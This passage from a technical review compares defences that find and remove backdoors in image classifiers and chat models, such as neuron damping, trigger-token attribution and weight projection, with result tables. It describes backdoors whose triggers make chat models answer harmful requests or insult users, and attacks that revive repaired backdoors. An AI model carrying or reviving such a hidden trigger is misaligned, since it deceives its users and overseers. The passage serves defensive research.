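$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat x_i + s_k)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all } j\ne k \text{ and all } i.$$

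This problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best answer if one exists. For each rival class $j$, only the image on which class $k$ trails class $j$ by the most matters, which reduces the conditions to one per rival.

Suppose there are two classes with $w_k - w_j = (3, 4)$, and class $k$ trails by 2, 4 and 5 points on three clean images. The vector $s$ has to close the largest gap, so $3s_1 + 4s_2 \ge 5$, and the shortest solution is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1. If the largest gap were 20 points, the shortest vector would have length 4. Backdoor training moves the boundary of the attacker's class towards the clean images, so that class should need an unusually short vector, which is what the defender looks for.

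On a backdoored ResNet-18, the vector for the attacker's class closely resembled the true TAC. This fits Yu's finding that the trigger's direction at that layer nearly matches the weights for the attacker's class, since $s_k$ is always a combination of differences between class weights. Iwahana and colleagues add the vector to the features of clean images and fine-tune the network to still give the correct labels, alongside ordinary training, rather than projecting the vector out, which mostly failed in Yu's tests. They report better results than earlier defences on three image datasets, but their method retrains the suspect network without pruning any neurons.

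### Pruning and retraining together again

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference, also retrain. (They are not the team behind OrthoPurify.) Their method, LMR, begins like RNP, by unlearning clean images in order to identify the attacker's class $c$. It then trains the network to keep that class well behind on clean images of other classes. If $z_j$ is the score for class $j$, the main loss is

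$$\max\big(0,\ z_c - \max_{j\neq c} z_j + 3\big).$$

If a picture of a cat scores 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 5 for the attacker's class, the loss is $5 - 6 + 3 = 2$, and it reaches zero only when the attacker's class trails "cat" by 3 points. A trigger then has to close a larger gap. Two other losses preserve accuracy on the remaining classes. A trigger could still add more than 3 points, so the evidence that the method works comes from its experiments.

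To choose which features to prune, LMR scores each feature $j$ by how much the training changed the last-layer weight connecting it to class $c$, $s_j = \lvert W^{\text{after}}_{c,j} - W^{\text{before}}_{c,j}\rvert$. It disconnects the highest-scoring features from every class, then fine-tunes briefly to restore accuracy on class $c$. The features stay disconnected during fine-tuning to keep the backdoor from returning.

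| Method | Sign of a backdoor neuron | Clean data | Gradient training | Retrains the suspect weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Quiet on clean inputs | A validation set | Fine-tuning after pruning | Yes |
| ANP | Sensitive to small changes | 500 images | Mask and perturbations | No |
| CLP | Large spectral norm | None | None | No |
| RNP | Mask near zero after unlearning | 500 images | A discarded copy, then a mask | No |
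| Iwahana and colleagues | Does not select neurons | A small set | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| LMR | Large change in its last-layer weight | About 1% of a dataset | Two rounds on the network | Yes |

Only CLP edits the network without any training. ANP and RNP use training to choose which neurons to prune, but the remaining neurons keep their original weights.

Yang and colleagues re-tested two of the older methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent.

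| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | RNP | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.36 / 96.00 | 95.67 / 4.04 | 92.54 / 0.76 | 95.85 / 0.44 |
| Trojan | 96.67 / 100 | 90.76 / 3.43 | 93.53 / 3.04 | 94.45 / 0.93 |
| Blended | 96.57 / 100 | 95.45 / 9.39 | 94.02 / 1.16 | 95.59 / 0.28 |
| Clean-label | 94.91 / 93.76 | 87.77 / 8.17 | 93.23 / 3.47 | 94.65 / 0.39 |
| SIG | 96.39 / 99.73 | 81.55 / 8.21 | 93.18 / 0.59 | 95.81 / 0.17 |
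| WaNet | 93.10 / 96.91 | 85.70 / 1.42 | 91.35 / 0.61 | 95.50 / 0.44 |
| DFST | 96.56 / 100 | 80.48 / 100 | 94.00 / 99.86 | 94.57 / 0.70 |

The last row, DFST, is the most relevant to the question of shared neurons. DFST shapes the network's internal features during training, and Fine-Pruning and RNP had little or no effect on it. LMR lowered the ASR to 0.70% and reduced accuracy by two points. RNP worked well on the other six attacks but reduced accuracy more than LMR did.

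RNP may have been at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues drew the clean images from 1% of the test set. For CIFAR-10 that is 100 images, a fifth of what RNP's developers used. LMR and the method of Iwahana and colleagues share a weakness, because both are designed to find a single class targeted by the attacker. It is unclear how well either would work against an attack that shifts every class to the next, since that attack has no single target class. CLP does not need to identify a target class, and it lowered the ASR of that attack from 93.9% to 1.1%.

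## How are backdoor neurons found and damped in language models?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, and several of the pruning methods in the previous section begin by working out which class the attacker wanted. A chat model writes open-ended text, so there is no list to search. In most of the backdoors in this section, the trigger makes the model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. The answers vary with the question, so experimenters use other language models to judge whether an attack succeeded.

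Neurons in a gated feed-forward layer also differ from those in most image networks in that their activations can be negative, because only one of each neuron's two sums passes through the gate function. A trigger can therefore reverse the sign of a neuron's activation as well as strengthen it, so a rule for finding backdoor neurons has to check for both.

### An early method that added noise

In *LLMBotomy* (Vörös, 2024), a team at the security company Sophos tried to disable backdoors by adding random noise to a very small number of neurons. The defender plants their own backdoors and looks for neurons that are both highly active and highly influential while the model produces the planted text. They then exclude any neurons that the model also relies on for ordinary text, and add noise to the rest.

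Vörös, Gelman and colleagues report in *LLM Backdoor Activations Stick Together* that this also weakened backdoors already in the model. On Pythia, an open language model, adding noise to about 0.002% of the neurons left only 1.7% of the planted words in the output and lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 1.6%. On Llama 2, 5% of the planted words remained and accuracy fell by 3.5%. Noise in randomly chosen neurons stopped the backdoors only when it made the model useless, so the choice of neurons mattered.

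The noise did not restore normal answers. In one of Vörös's examples, a planted sentence about deleting a folder turned into stray letters and punctuation. This blocks the attacker's output, but the model still does not answer as if the trigger were absent, which is the first goal of repair.

### Searching for a substitute trigger

Li and colleagues (not the team that developed RNP) published DeCNIP as a preprint in July 2026. It aims to restore a proper refusal by finding strings that act like the trigger, using them to identify suspicious neurons, and damping those neurons without any training.

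Two preliminary experiments motivated the search. In the first, Li and colleagues planted backdoors and tried other triggers on 50 harmful questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 70% of them with the original trigger, "BadMagic", 36% with "Magic" and 52% with "agic". Their conclusion that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its exact form is too strong, because every alternative was a piece of the original and most worked less well. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "gic" worked only 6% of the time. The experiment also did not test an unrelated word or no trigger at all, so it is unclear how often these models would have answered anyway.

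In the second experiment, they compared activations in different layers. In the early layers, a harmful question produced similar activations with and without the trigger. By the middle layers, the activations for the triggered question had moved towards those for harmless requests. The trigger apparently makes the model process a harmful question as if it were harmless.

DeCNIP therefore searches for short strings that, when placed before harmful questions, make the model's output resemble its output for harmless requests. It keeps the strings that produce harmful answers often enough. Most of those it found were gibberish with no visible relation to the planted trigger, but they worked about as well. On Llama-2-7B, their average ASR was 80.3%, compared with 82.4% for the original triggers.

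"Often enough" meant at least 90% of the original trigger's ASR. But Li and colleagues assume a defender who lacks the trigger and so doesn't know its ASR. A fixed threshold would not be an easy replacement, because on Gemma-2-9B the planted triggers themselves worked only 21% to 37% of the time. A threshold of 60% would have rejected every string the search found there.

### Two tests for a suspicious neuron

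DeCNIP next runs three sets of prompts through the model: harmless requests, harmful questions, and harmful questions with the strings it found. It averages each neuron's activation over each set. The baseline for neuron $j$ is the midpoint of the first two averages,

$$A^{\text{norm}}_j = \tfrac12\big(A^{\text{harmless}}_j + A^{\text{harmful}}_j\big),$$

and DeCNIP compares this with the triggered average, $A^{\text{trig}}_j$. A neuron is *over-activated* if both averages are positive and

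$$A^{\text{trig}}_j - A^{\text{norm}}_j > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A^{\text{trig}}_j - A^{\text{norm}}_j}{A^{\text{norm}}_j} > \lambda.$$

It is *sign-flipping* if the two averages have opposite signs and

$$\lvert A^{\text{trig}}_j - A^{\text{norm}}_j\rvert > \eta.$$

The thresholds depend on the model. Li and colleagues set $\eta$ between 1 and 1.5 and $\lambda$ to 0.25 or 0.5. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the tests would sort four invented neurons as follows.

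| Neuron | Harmless | Harmful | Baseline | Triggered | Change | Relative change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Over-activated |
| B | 8.4 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 | Kept |
| C | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | – | Sign-flipping |
| D | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.53 | Over-activated |

Neuron A is nearly inactive unless the trigger is present, which is the pattern a defender hopes to find. Neuron B's activation changes by more than $\eta$, but the change is small relative to its activation without the trigger. Neuron C's activation changes sign.

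Neuron D passes the formula's test but does not meet Li and colleagues' written definition of a backdoor-critical neuron, which requires a triggered activation distinctly different from those on *both* kinds of normal prompt. D's triggered activation of 4.6 is close to the 5.0 it has on every harmless request, so it may be active whenever the model is about to answer. It passes the test because the formula averages 5.0 and 1.0, which gives a baseline typical of neither kind of prompt.

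The tests also exclude neurons that the trigger suppresses. A neuron whose activation falls from 3.0 to 0.5 passes neither test, even if it normally promotes refusal. This is sensible, because damping the neuron would lower its activation further.

### Damping by a factor

A gated layer has three weight matrices. $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ produce the two sums, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the activations into the layer's output. DeCNIP makes a separate list for each matrix, using both tests for $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ but only the over-activation test for $W_{\text{gate}}$. It then multiplies the listed weights by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

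If a neuron is on both incoming lists, the effects of damping multiply. Suppose its gate sum is 4 and its other sum is 3. With SiLU, a common gate function, the gate value is 3.93 and the neuron's activation is $3.93 \cdot 3 = 11.8$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the sums become 0.4 and 0.3, the gate value falls to 0.24, and the activation falls to $0.24 \cdot 0.3 = 0.07$. The activation is now 0.6% of its former value, so this damping almost prunes the neuron.

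The list for $W_{\text{out}}$ seems to contain coordinates of the residual stream rather than hidden neurons, because that matrix produces the layer's output. Damping one of these coordinates shrinks the layer's output along it. This is a partial projection, like those in the earlier sections, with a coordinate axis as the direction.

### Results on six models

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and on Llama-2-70B-Chat. They planted two backdoors, VPI and Sleeper Agent, by fine-tuning, and two more, BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, by editing the weights directly. JailbreakEdit's trigger makes the model answer harmful requests in general.

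The defender had 50 harmful questions and 100 ordinary ones. The test used about 700 other harmful prompts. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier judged the response unsafe and another confirmed that it followed the harmful instruction. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, averaged over the five smaller models.

| Attack | Planted by | Before repair | After DeCNIP, found strings | After DeCNIP, original trigger |
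|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | Direct editing | 68.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| JailbreakEdit | Direct editing | 43.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| VPI | Fine-tuning | 73.4 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Sleeper Agent | Fine-tuning | 74.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

DeCNIP reduced the ASR about as much for backdoors planted by editing the weights directly as for those planted by fine-tuning. This makes sense because DeCNIP examines only activations, so it doesn't matter how the weights were changed. It also doesn't need the original weights, which OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify require.

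The JailbreakEdit results are the more reliable evidence for this, because several of Li and colleagues' tables label what appear to be the BadEdit results "Badnet", the name of an attack that uses poisoned data, and both attacks used the trigger "BadMagic". But some JailbreakEdit results are less informative than they look. On Gemma, the edited model solved only about 1% of programming problems, compared with about 60% for the other backdoored versions, so the attack had already badly damaged the model.

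Llama-2 was the hardest family to repair. After treatment, the average ASR for the original triggers was 10.5% on Llama-2-7B and 1.5% or less on the other four smaller models. On Llama-2-70B, the average fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

The next table compares DeCNIP with seven other defences, again averaging over the five smaller models and four attacks. The HumanEval score is the percentage of the programming problems that the model solves at the first attempt. MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversation and is scored out of 10 by another model.

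| Defence | ASR, original trigger | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 52% | 7.6 |
| General-purpose pruning | 29.9% | 27% | 6.0 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 52.3% | 50% | 7.4 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22.6% | 32% | 6.7 |
| CleanGen (replaces suspicious tokens) | 37.9% | 51% | 7.4 |
| CROW | 44.6% | 50% | 7.4 |
| PURE (prunes attention heads) | 31.8% | 11% | 3.8 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.1% | 16% | 3.7 |
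| DeCNIP | 2.5% | 51% | 7.2 |

On average, no other defence achieved a low ASR while keeping the model usable. Safety fine-tuning came close on Gemma and Qwen3-8B, where it left an ASR of 2% to 3%. On Qwen2.5-7B it reduced the ASR to 1.2%, but the model then solved almost none of the programming problems. PURE and gradient-based pruning were at a disadvantage because they were designed for text classifiers.

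Li and colleagues say that repaired models keep about 97% of their performance, which matches the average over three benchmarks. The models kept nearly all of their score on everyday instructions and about 97% of their HumanEval score, but 94.5% of their MT-Bench score. Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench score fell by a tenth, from 8.23 to 7.41.

### How few neurons, and how much damping?

DeCNIP damped between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons, depending on the model and attack. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons, so 0.1% would be roughly 350. Li and colleagues adjusted $\eta$ and $\lambda$ for each model to keep the share of damped neurons in a reasonable range, so that share does not measure how many neurons a backdoor occupies.

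This small share may be compatible with the redundant storage that Li and Kim found, because DeCNIP edits every layer at once and can weaken all the copies together. Li and Kim's repair had to cover 12 consecutive feed-forward layers, or four to six if it also undid the changes to attention. The backdoors also differ, since Li and Kim's models had to produce insults or unwarranted refusals, whereas those in the DeCNIP experiments only had to stop refusing.

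Li and colleagues report the effect of varying the damping factor for one backdoor on each of three models, and the numbers match those for VPI. Each cell gives the ASR, then the HumanEval score, both in percent.

| $\alpha$ | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pruned) | 0.14 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.85 | 4.17 / 1.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 / 4.51 | 2.36 / 1.34 | 4.72 / 12.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 / 47.92 | 4.72 / 79.34 | 4.75 / 57.36 |
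| 0.25 | 1.81 / 48.52 | 41.67 / 79.51 | 8.61 / 59.05 |
| 0.5 | 15.28 / 48.76 | 68.47 / 80.24 | 15.00 / 59.17 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 86.53 / 48.90 | 78.47 / 80.98 | 26.53 / 60.37 |

Pruning the flagged neurons destroyed the models' ability to write code, so ordinary tasks also depend heavily on these neurons. The method works because reducing them to a tenth of their strength mostly disables the backdoor, but the models can still do ordinary tasks.

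The safe range for $\alpha$ can be narrow. On Qwen3-8B, a value of 0.01 ruined the model and 0.25 left an ASR of 42%. Li and colleagues list their setting as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. Their main results match those for 0.1, and a defender who copied 0.01 would ruin the model.

Li and colleagues also tested leaving each of the three matrices unedited in turn. This usually had a small effect, though they conclude that editing all three is crucial. Across the five models, leaving $W_{\text{gate}}$ or $W_{\text{in}}$ unedited never raised the ASR by more than four points. Leaving $W_{\text{out}}$ unedited raised it from 0.42% to 11.08% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.14% to 9.00% on Llama-2-7B, and by at most 2.4 points on the other three models. The most important edit may therefore be the one to $W_{\text{out}}$, which changes the layer's output coordinates rather than its neurons.

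The clean scores in this experiment are noisy. On Qwen2.5-7B, leaving $W_{\text{in}}$ unedited lowered the score on everyday instructions from 67.55% to 49.10%, even though this version changed fewer weights. Differences of a few points between versions are therefore hard to interpret.

### Do the neurons belong to the backdoor?

DeCNIP relies on the premise that if a string makes a backdoored model give harmful answers, it does so through the backdoor, and the neurons it activates belong to the backdoor. But such strings also exist for models that nobody has attacked, and Li and colleagues adapted their search from a technique that produces them for ordinary aligned models.

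Other work on detecting backdoors has met the same difficulty. According to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), most of the adversarial strings that trigger searches find are by-products of training, not planted triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls accidental triggers "natural trojans". *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition to recover planted triggers from language models. Finding strings that forced the attacker's output was much easier than finding the actual triggers, and it was hard to tell intended triggers from unintended ones.

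The neuron tests do not filter out accidental triggers. Suppose that a string uses no backdoor and merely makes the model treat a harmful question as harmless. A neuron's triggered activation then equals its average on harmless requests. If that average is $a$ and its average on harmful questions is $h$, the change from the baseline is

$$a - \frac{a+h}{2} = \frac{a-h}{2}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, a neuron passes the absolute test if it is more than two units more active on harmless requests than on harmful ones. If both averages are positive and $\lambda = 0.25$, it also passes the relative test when $a$ is at least 1.67 times $h$. Neuron D is an example. A clean model could have many such neurons, and damping them would make a model refuse more readily with or without a backdoor.

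Some of the evidence suggests that the strings exploit the backdoor. They were about as effective as the planted trigger in each model, even where the trigger was weak. On Qwen3-8B, they had an average ASR of 75% to 85% for three of the backdoors but only 26% for JailbreakEdit, whose own trigger reached 24%. If the strings exploited only a general weakness of Qwen3-8B, their ASR should not depend so much on the backdoor. But the difference could also arise because training a model to answer harmful questions can weaken its refusals in general, which would make any search easier, and JailbreakEdit involves no such training.

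The repair also worked against the original triggers, which the search had not found. Li and colleagues report these figures as results "on" the original triggers, which seems to mean that they used the strings found by the search to repair the model and the original triggers to test it. So the strings and triggers share some mechanism inside the model. It could be the backdoor, or the last part of the process by which any successful attack gets past refusal.

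Li and colleagues don't report two controls that would distinguish these explanations. The first is to run the whole procedure on a clean model and see whether it finds equally strong strings and the same neurons. The second is to measure how often the model answers harmful questions *without* a trigger, before and after the repair. They also don't damp an equal number of random neurons, although the Sophos team had made that comparison with noise.

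Li and colleagues show that the repaired models still answer ordinary requests, so damping did not cause widespread refusal. But ordinary instructions, such as describing an atom, are an easy test. The models are more likely to wrongly refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as which household chemicals not to mix, and Li and colleagues did not test these separately. NEEDLE explicitly protects the model's refusal subspace, whereas DeCNIP has no step that separates the backdoor from refusal.

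The distinction may not matter much to a defender who only wants harmful answers to stop. But if DeCNIP damps neurons the model needs to give any harmful answer, the part of the backdoor that detects the trigger may still be intact. In either case, the search works only for backdoors that unlock harmful answers, not for those that make the model insult users or leak an access key.

### Patcher, which starts from one reported failure

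*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by starting from one prompt that a user reports and the unsafe answer it produced. The defender has the model's weights but does not know whether the prompt contains a trigger or the model simply failed to refuse.

Patcher first measures how much each token of the prompt contributed to the answer. If $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ and $\mathcal L$ is the negative log-probability of the reported answer, the token's score is

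$$S_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L\rVert,$$

the size of the gradient. A high score means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of that answer. Patcher splits the scores into a high group and a low group with a standard clustering method, and treats the high-scoring tokens as the trigger. For example, scores of 9, 8, 7, 2, 1 and 1 would mark the first three tokens. The number of trigger tokens does not have to be known in advance.

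Patcher therefore locates part of the prompt, not a set of neurons. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it found 90% to 98% of the trigger's tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it marked were part of the trigger. Four of the five attacks used the same trigger, "Current year: 2026", so these numbers may not hold for very different triggers.

The second stage is training, so Patcher is not a repair in this report's sense. It takes 150 harmful prompts, inserts the suspected trigger at random positions, and fine-tunes the model to refuse them with and without the trigger. The full loss is

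$$\mathcal L_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal L_{\text{KL-harm}} + \mathcal L_{\text{KL-safe}}.$$

The last two terms keep the model's word probabilities close to their original values on harmful prompts without the trigger and on 150 harmless prompts. Training makes ten passes over this data and updates a LoRA adapter.

Gao and colleagues tested five backdoors on Llama-3.1-8B models fine-tuned for four tasks. The ASR fell from 91–99% to 0–5%, and task accuracy fell by at most five points. Both parts of the loss were necessary. Without the triggered examples, the ASR stayed at 88% or more. Without the two terms that limit changes, accuracy on a two-way sentiment task dropped to 49%, no better than guessing.

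Knowing the trigger was not enough by itself. Mudjacking, an earlier repair method, left an ASR of 10% to 32% when Gao and colleagues gave it the exact trigger too. They also ran two checks missing for DeCNIP. Patcher changed clean models little, and the success rate of five ordinary jailbreak methods, which rewrite a prompt to get past refusal without using a backdoor, stayed low on repaired models.

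Patcher depends on the report containing the trigger. In one test, either of two independent triggers could activate the backdoor. Gao and colleagues removed both by running Patcher twice, but they assumed that the reported prompt contained both. If it had contained only one, the report would have included no evidence of the other.

Patcher's first stage could still help someone who wants to edit neurons without training. It would give DeCNIP the planted trigger, or most of it, instead of a substitute that might be unrelated to the backdoor. The baseline in DeCNIP's neuron tests would still need fixing, because even the real trigger makes neurons like D look suspicious.

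## What does a repair cost, and how can one tell that it worked?

Every repair described so far has at least one setting, such as DeCNIP's damping factor, that controls how strong the edit is. A stronger edit removes more of the backdoor, but also more of everything else that depends on the same weights. Defenders usually judge the result by its ASR and average clean score, but both can look good even when the model is still broken.

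### The settings that trade removal against damage

Subtracting a task vector has one setting, the scale $\alpha$. OrthoPurify has two: the number of directions $k$ that it compares, and the angle above which it removes a direction. Raising $k$ or lowering the angle makes the edit stronger. ProtoPurify has a score threshold and a factor for shrinking the pieces that exceed it. NEEDLE removes one direction per layer, so the strength of its edit depends mainly on how many layers it edits.

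The neuron methods need a rule for how many neurons to edit, such as ANP's mask threshold or CLP's number of standard deviations. DeCNIP also has the damping factor. (The notation is a trap here, because a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger edit in TBAR and ProtoPurify but a weaker one in DeCNIP.)

The same repair method can lower accuracy more when it removes one backdoor than when it removes another. On the scene dataset SUN397, fine-tuning had raised the accuracy of Abdelraheem and colleagues' image classifiers by about 13 points. Removing the noise-square backdoor with TBAR erased 29% of that gain, while removing the faint-noise backdoor erased 10%. The attack success rate ended at about 1% or less in both cases.

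Choosing a setting is simple for a defender who has the trigger. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, ran each method at several settings, rejected every result with an ASR above 10%, and kept the most accurate of the rest. They tried seven pruning fractions from 10% to 95% for Fine-Pruning and eight mask thresholds for ANP. A defender without the trigger can only measure how accuracy falls as the edit gets stronger, so they have to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up.

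The damage is also hard to detect if the model did poorly on the test before the repair. Llama-2-7B-Chat solved an average of 11.28% of the HumanEval programming problems before Li and colleagues applied DeCNIP and 10.74% afterward. The drop is small, but the model had little programming ability to lose. General-purpose pruning lowered the score to 4.05%, so the test can at least detect severe damage.

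### When the attacker's phrase disappears but the answer does not come back

A repair can lower the ASR simply by ruining the model. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, clean fine-tuning lowered the Blended attack's ASR on Qwen3-VL's question answering from 97.46% to 0.20%, but it also lowered the clean score from 83.56 to 8.66. ANP ruined LLaVA without removing the VLOOD backdoor. The clean score fell from 70.18 to 0.13, while the ASR stayed at 99.02%.

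Checking the clean score reveals these failures. It is harder to notice a model that handles ordinary inputs well but still fails whenever the trigger is present. An independent replication of *Backdoor Attribution*, a paper on backdoors in language models, shows how common this can be. One of the paper's two proposed interventions switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The other subtracts a "backdoor vector", built from those heads' average activations, from one layer while the model is running.

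The replication used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Both were tested on 256 instructions that were not in the training data. Another language model classified each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. On a sample of 280 answers, that model was right 95.4% of the time and the human checker 96.1%.

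Switching off 32 attention heads in Llama-2 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to about 65% when only the exact phrase counted as a success. But the model still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts, often just changing "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". Subtracting the vector at layer 20 lowered the ASR to below 5%, but 69.5% of the answers were the attacker's sentence without its first two words.

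The replication therefore scores the backdoor by how many good answers are missing:

$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{share expected without the trigger}}.$$

For Llama-2, the best layer gave 30.47% good answers where 65.63% were expected, so the score is $1 - 30.47/65.63 = 53.6\%$. For Qwen, it is $1 - 20.70/73.83 = 72.0\%$. By this measure, the vector removed 46% of the backdoor in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen, compared with the 95% and 75% suggested by the exact-phrase ASR.

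The best layer for subtracting the vector also depended on the measure. Layer 20 gave the lowest exact-phrase ASR on Llama-2, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

The behavioural score can also mislead, because it counts every missing good answer as a sign of the backdoor, even if the intervention has made the model worse at everything. To distinguish the backdoor from general damage, an experimenter has to run the repaired model without the trigger as well. The replication did this for the attention heads. On Qwen, ordinary answers started to get worse with two heads switched off, but the exact-phrase ASR did not fall until four were off, so no number of heads lowered the ASR without also making ordinary answers worse.

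These results cover two small models and one fixed phrase, and they come from subtracting a vector at run time, not from editing weights. The same problem could still affect weight edits tested in this way. Kim and colleagues also score their refusal backdoor by whether the model gives the attacker's response, and a refusal is easy to reword. The problem is probably smaller for OrthoPurify's "you have been hacked lol", because there is no obvious similar phrase for a model to produce instead.

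### What should the ASR be compared with?

Kim and colleagues also report the accidental trigger rate, which is the share of *untriggered* prompts that produce the attacker's output. This makes the ASR easier to interpret. If the two rates are equal after a repair, the trigger no longer has any effect. The table gives both rates for the models repaired with NEEDLE.

| Backdoor | Model and trigger | With the trigger | Without it |
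|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Gemma, "BadMagic" | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Insult | Gemma, year | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Insult | Qwen, "BadMagic" | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Insult | Qwen, year | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Refusal | Gemma, "BadMagic" | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | Gemma, year | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Refusal | Qwen, "BadMagic" | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Refusal | Qwen, year | 15.5% | 0.5% |

The trigger no longer works for the insult backdoor, but users who did nothing unusual still occasionally receive an insult. NEEDLE does not remove these insults, while fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers (OSFT) lowered their rate to between 0% and 1%. For three of the four refusal models, the trigger still makes a clear difference.

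Each rate comes from about 200 prompts, so even an observed 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If each attempt succeeds independently 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). That may be tolerable if the backdoor only produces an insult, but one success is enough to leak an access key.

### Gone, or only dormant?

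A repair can pass all these tests and still leave most of the backdoor in the weights. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this by training repaired image classifiers again for five passes over 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean. The poisoned ones numbered less than 1% of those the attacker had originally used, or fewer than 25 in one of their CIFAR-10 settings.

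ASR returned to about 82% on average in models repaired with ANP and about 85% in models repaired with FST, a fine-tuning method. Clean control models that went through the same training kept a low ASR, so the repaired models must have retained something that clean models lack. Fu and Gao later found the same rapid return after one pass in their tests on language-model adapters, described earlier.

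One repair, "exact purification", remained effective after the model was retrained on poisoned images. It fine-tunes the model on images that contain the real trigger and have correct labels. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.09% to 1.34%, and retraining raised the rate only to 2.22%. Using a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one gave a similarly low ASR at first but much less protection against retraining.

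Min and colleagues explain the difference by mixing the weights of the backdoored model $\theta_b$ and the repaired model $\theta'$:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_b + t\,\theta'.$$

The mixture is the repaired model at $t = 1$ and the backdoored one at $t = 0$. For most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% when somewhat more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. After exact purification, it stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. The paper concludes that the other repairs stop too close to the backdoored model. Its own method trains on reconstructed triggers, but it computes each gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, which pushes the repaired model farther away. In the same ResNet-18 test, the model repaired this way had an ASR of 4.55% after retraining.

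A repair that barely changes the weights seems easy to reverse, which is a problem for anyone who wants the smallest possible edit. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, though, because the weights could move a long way in directions unrelated to the backdoor.

### Reviving a backdoor without touching the weights

An outside attacker usually can't retrain a repaired model. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, change the trigger instead. They search for one small perturbation that, when added to the original trigger, makes a repaired model give the attacker's label again. They describe versions for an attacker who has the repaired weights, one who can only query the model, and one who develops the perturbation on other repaired models.

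They were looking for such a trigger because of what they had measured inside the models. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" starts with the neurons that the trigger changes most in the backdoored model. It then measures how similarly two models activate those neurons on triggered images, with a score $S$ that is 1 for identical patterns. For each layer, the coefficient is

$$\frac{S_{\text{repaired}} - S_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S_{\text{clean}}},$$

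where both scores are similarities to the backdoored model, and the final value is the average over layers. If the repaired model scores 0.8 and a clean one 0.4, the result is $0.4/0.6 = 0.67$, so the repaired model is two thirds of the way from clean to backdoored. Zhu and colleagues found that this coefficient stayed high after repairs that had brought the ASR close to zero. Computing it takes the trigger, the backdoored model and a clean twin, so it is a tool for researchers rather than defenders.

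In their version of such an attack, Min and colleagues train a small network to add a faint perturbation to each image, so that the repaired model responds as it would after retraining. The perturbations raised the ASR on triggered images by an average of 66 points across five repairs. Perturbations made for one repair also partly worked on others, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

It is difficult to tell whether such attacks revive the old backdoor or simply fool the classifier, because small perturbations can fool clean classifiers too. The perturbations in Min and colleagues' first version did fool clean models. They then added a penalty for affecting a model that had gone through exact purification, and the revised perturbations had little effect on clean models. That result is partly due to the penalty itself. The stronger evidence for a revived backdoor is that the revised perturbations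 had little effect on images without the trigger, so the repaired models must still have been responding to the trigger.

Yang and colleagues looked for leftovers in the weights. If $D_l$ holds the hijacked directions of matrix $l$, and $\Delta W_l$ and $\Delta W'_l$ are its updates before and after a repair, the share of energy left along those directions is

$$r = \frac{\sum_l \lVert \Delta W'_l D_l\rVert^2}{\sum_l \lVert \Delta W_l D_l\rVert^2}.$$

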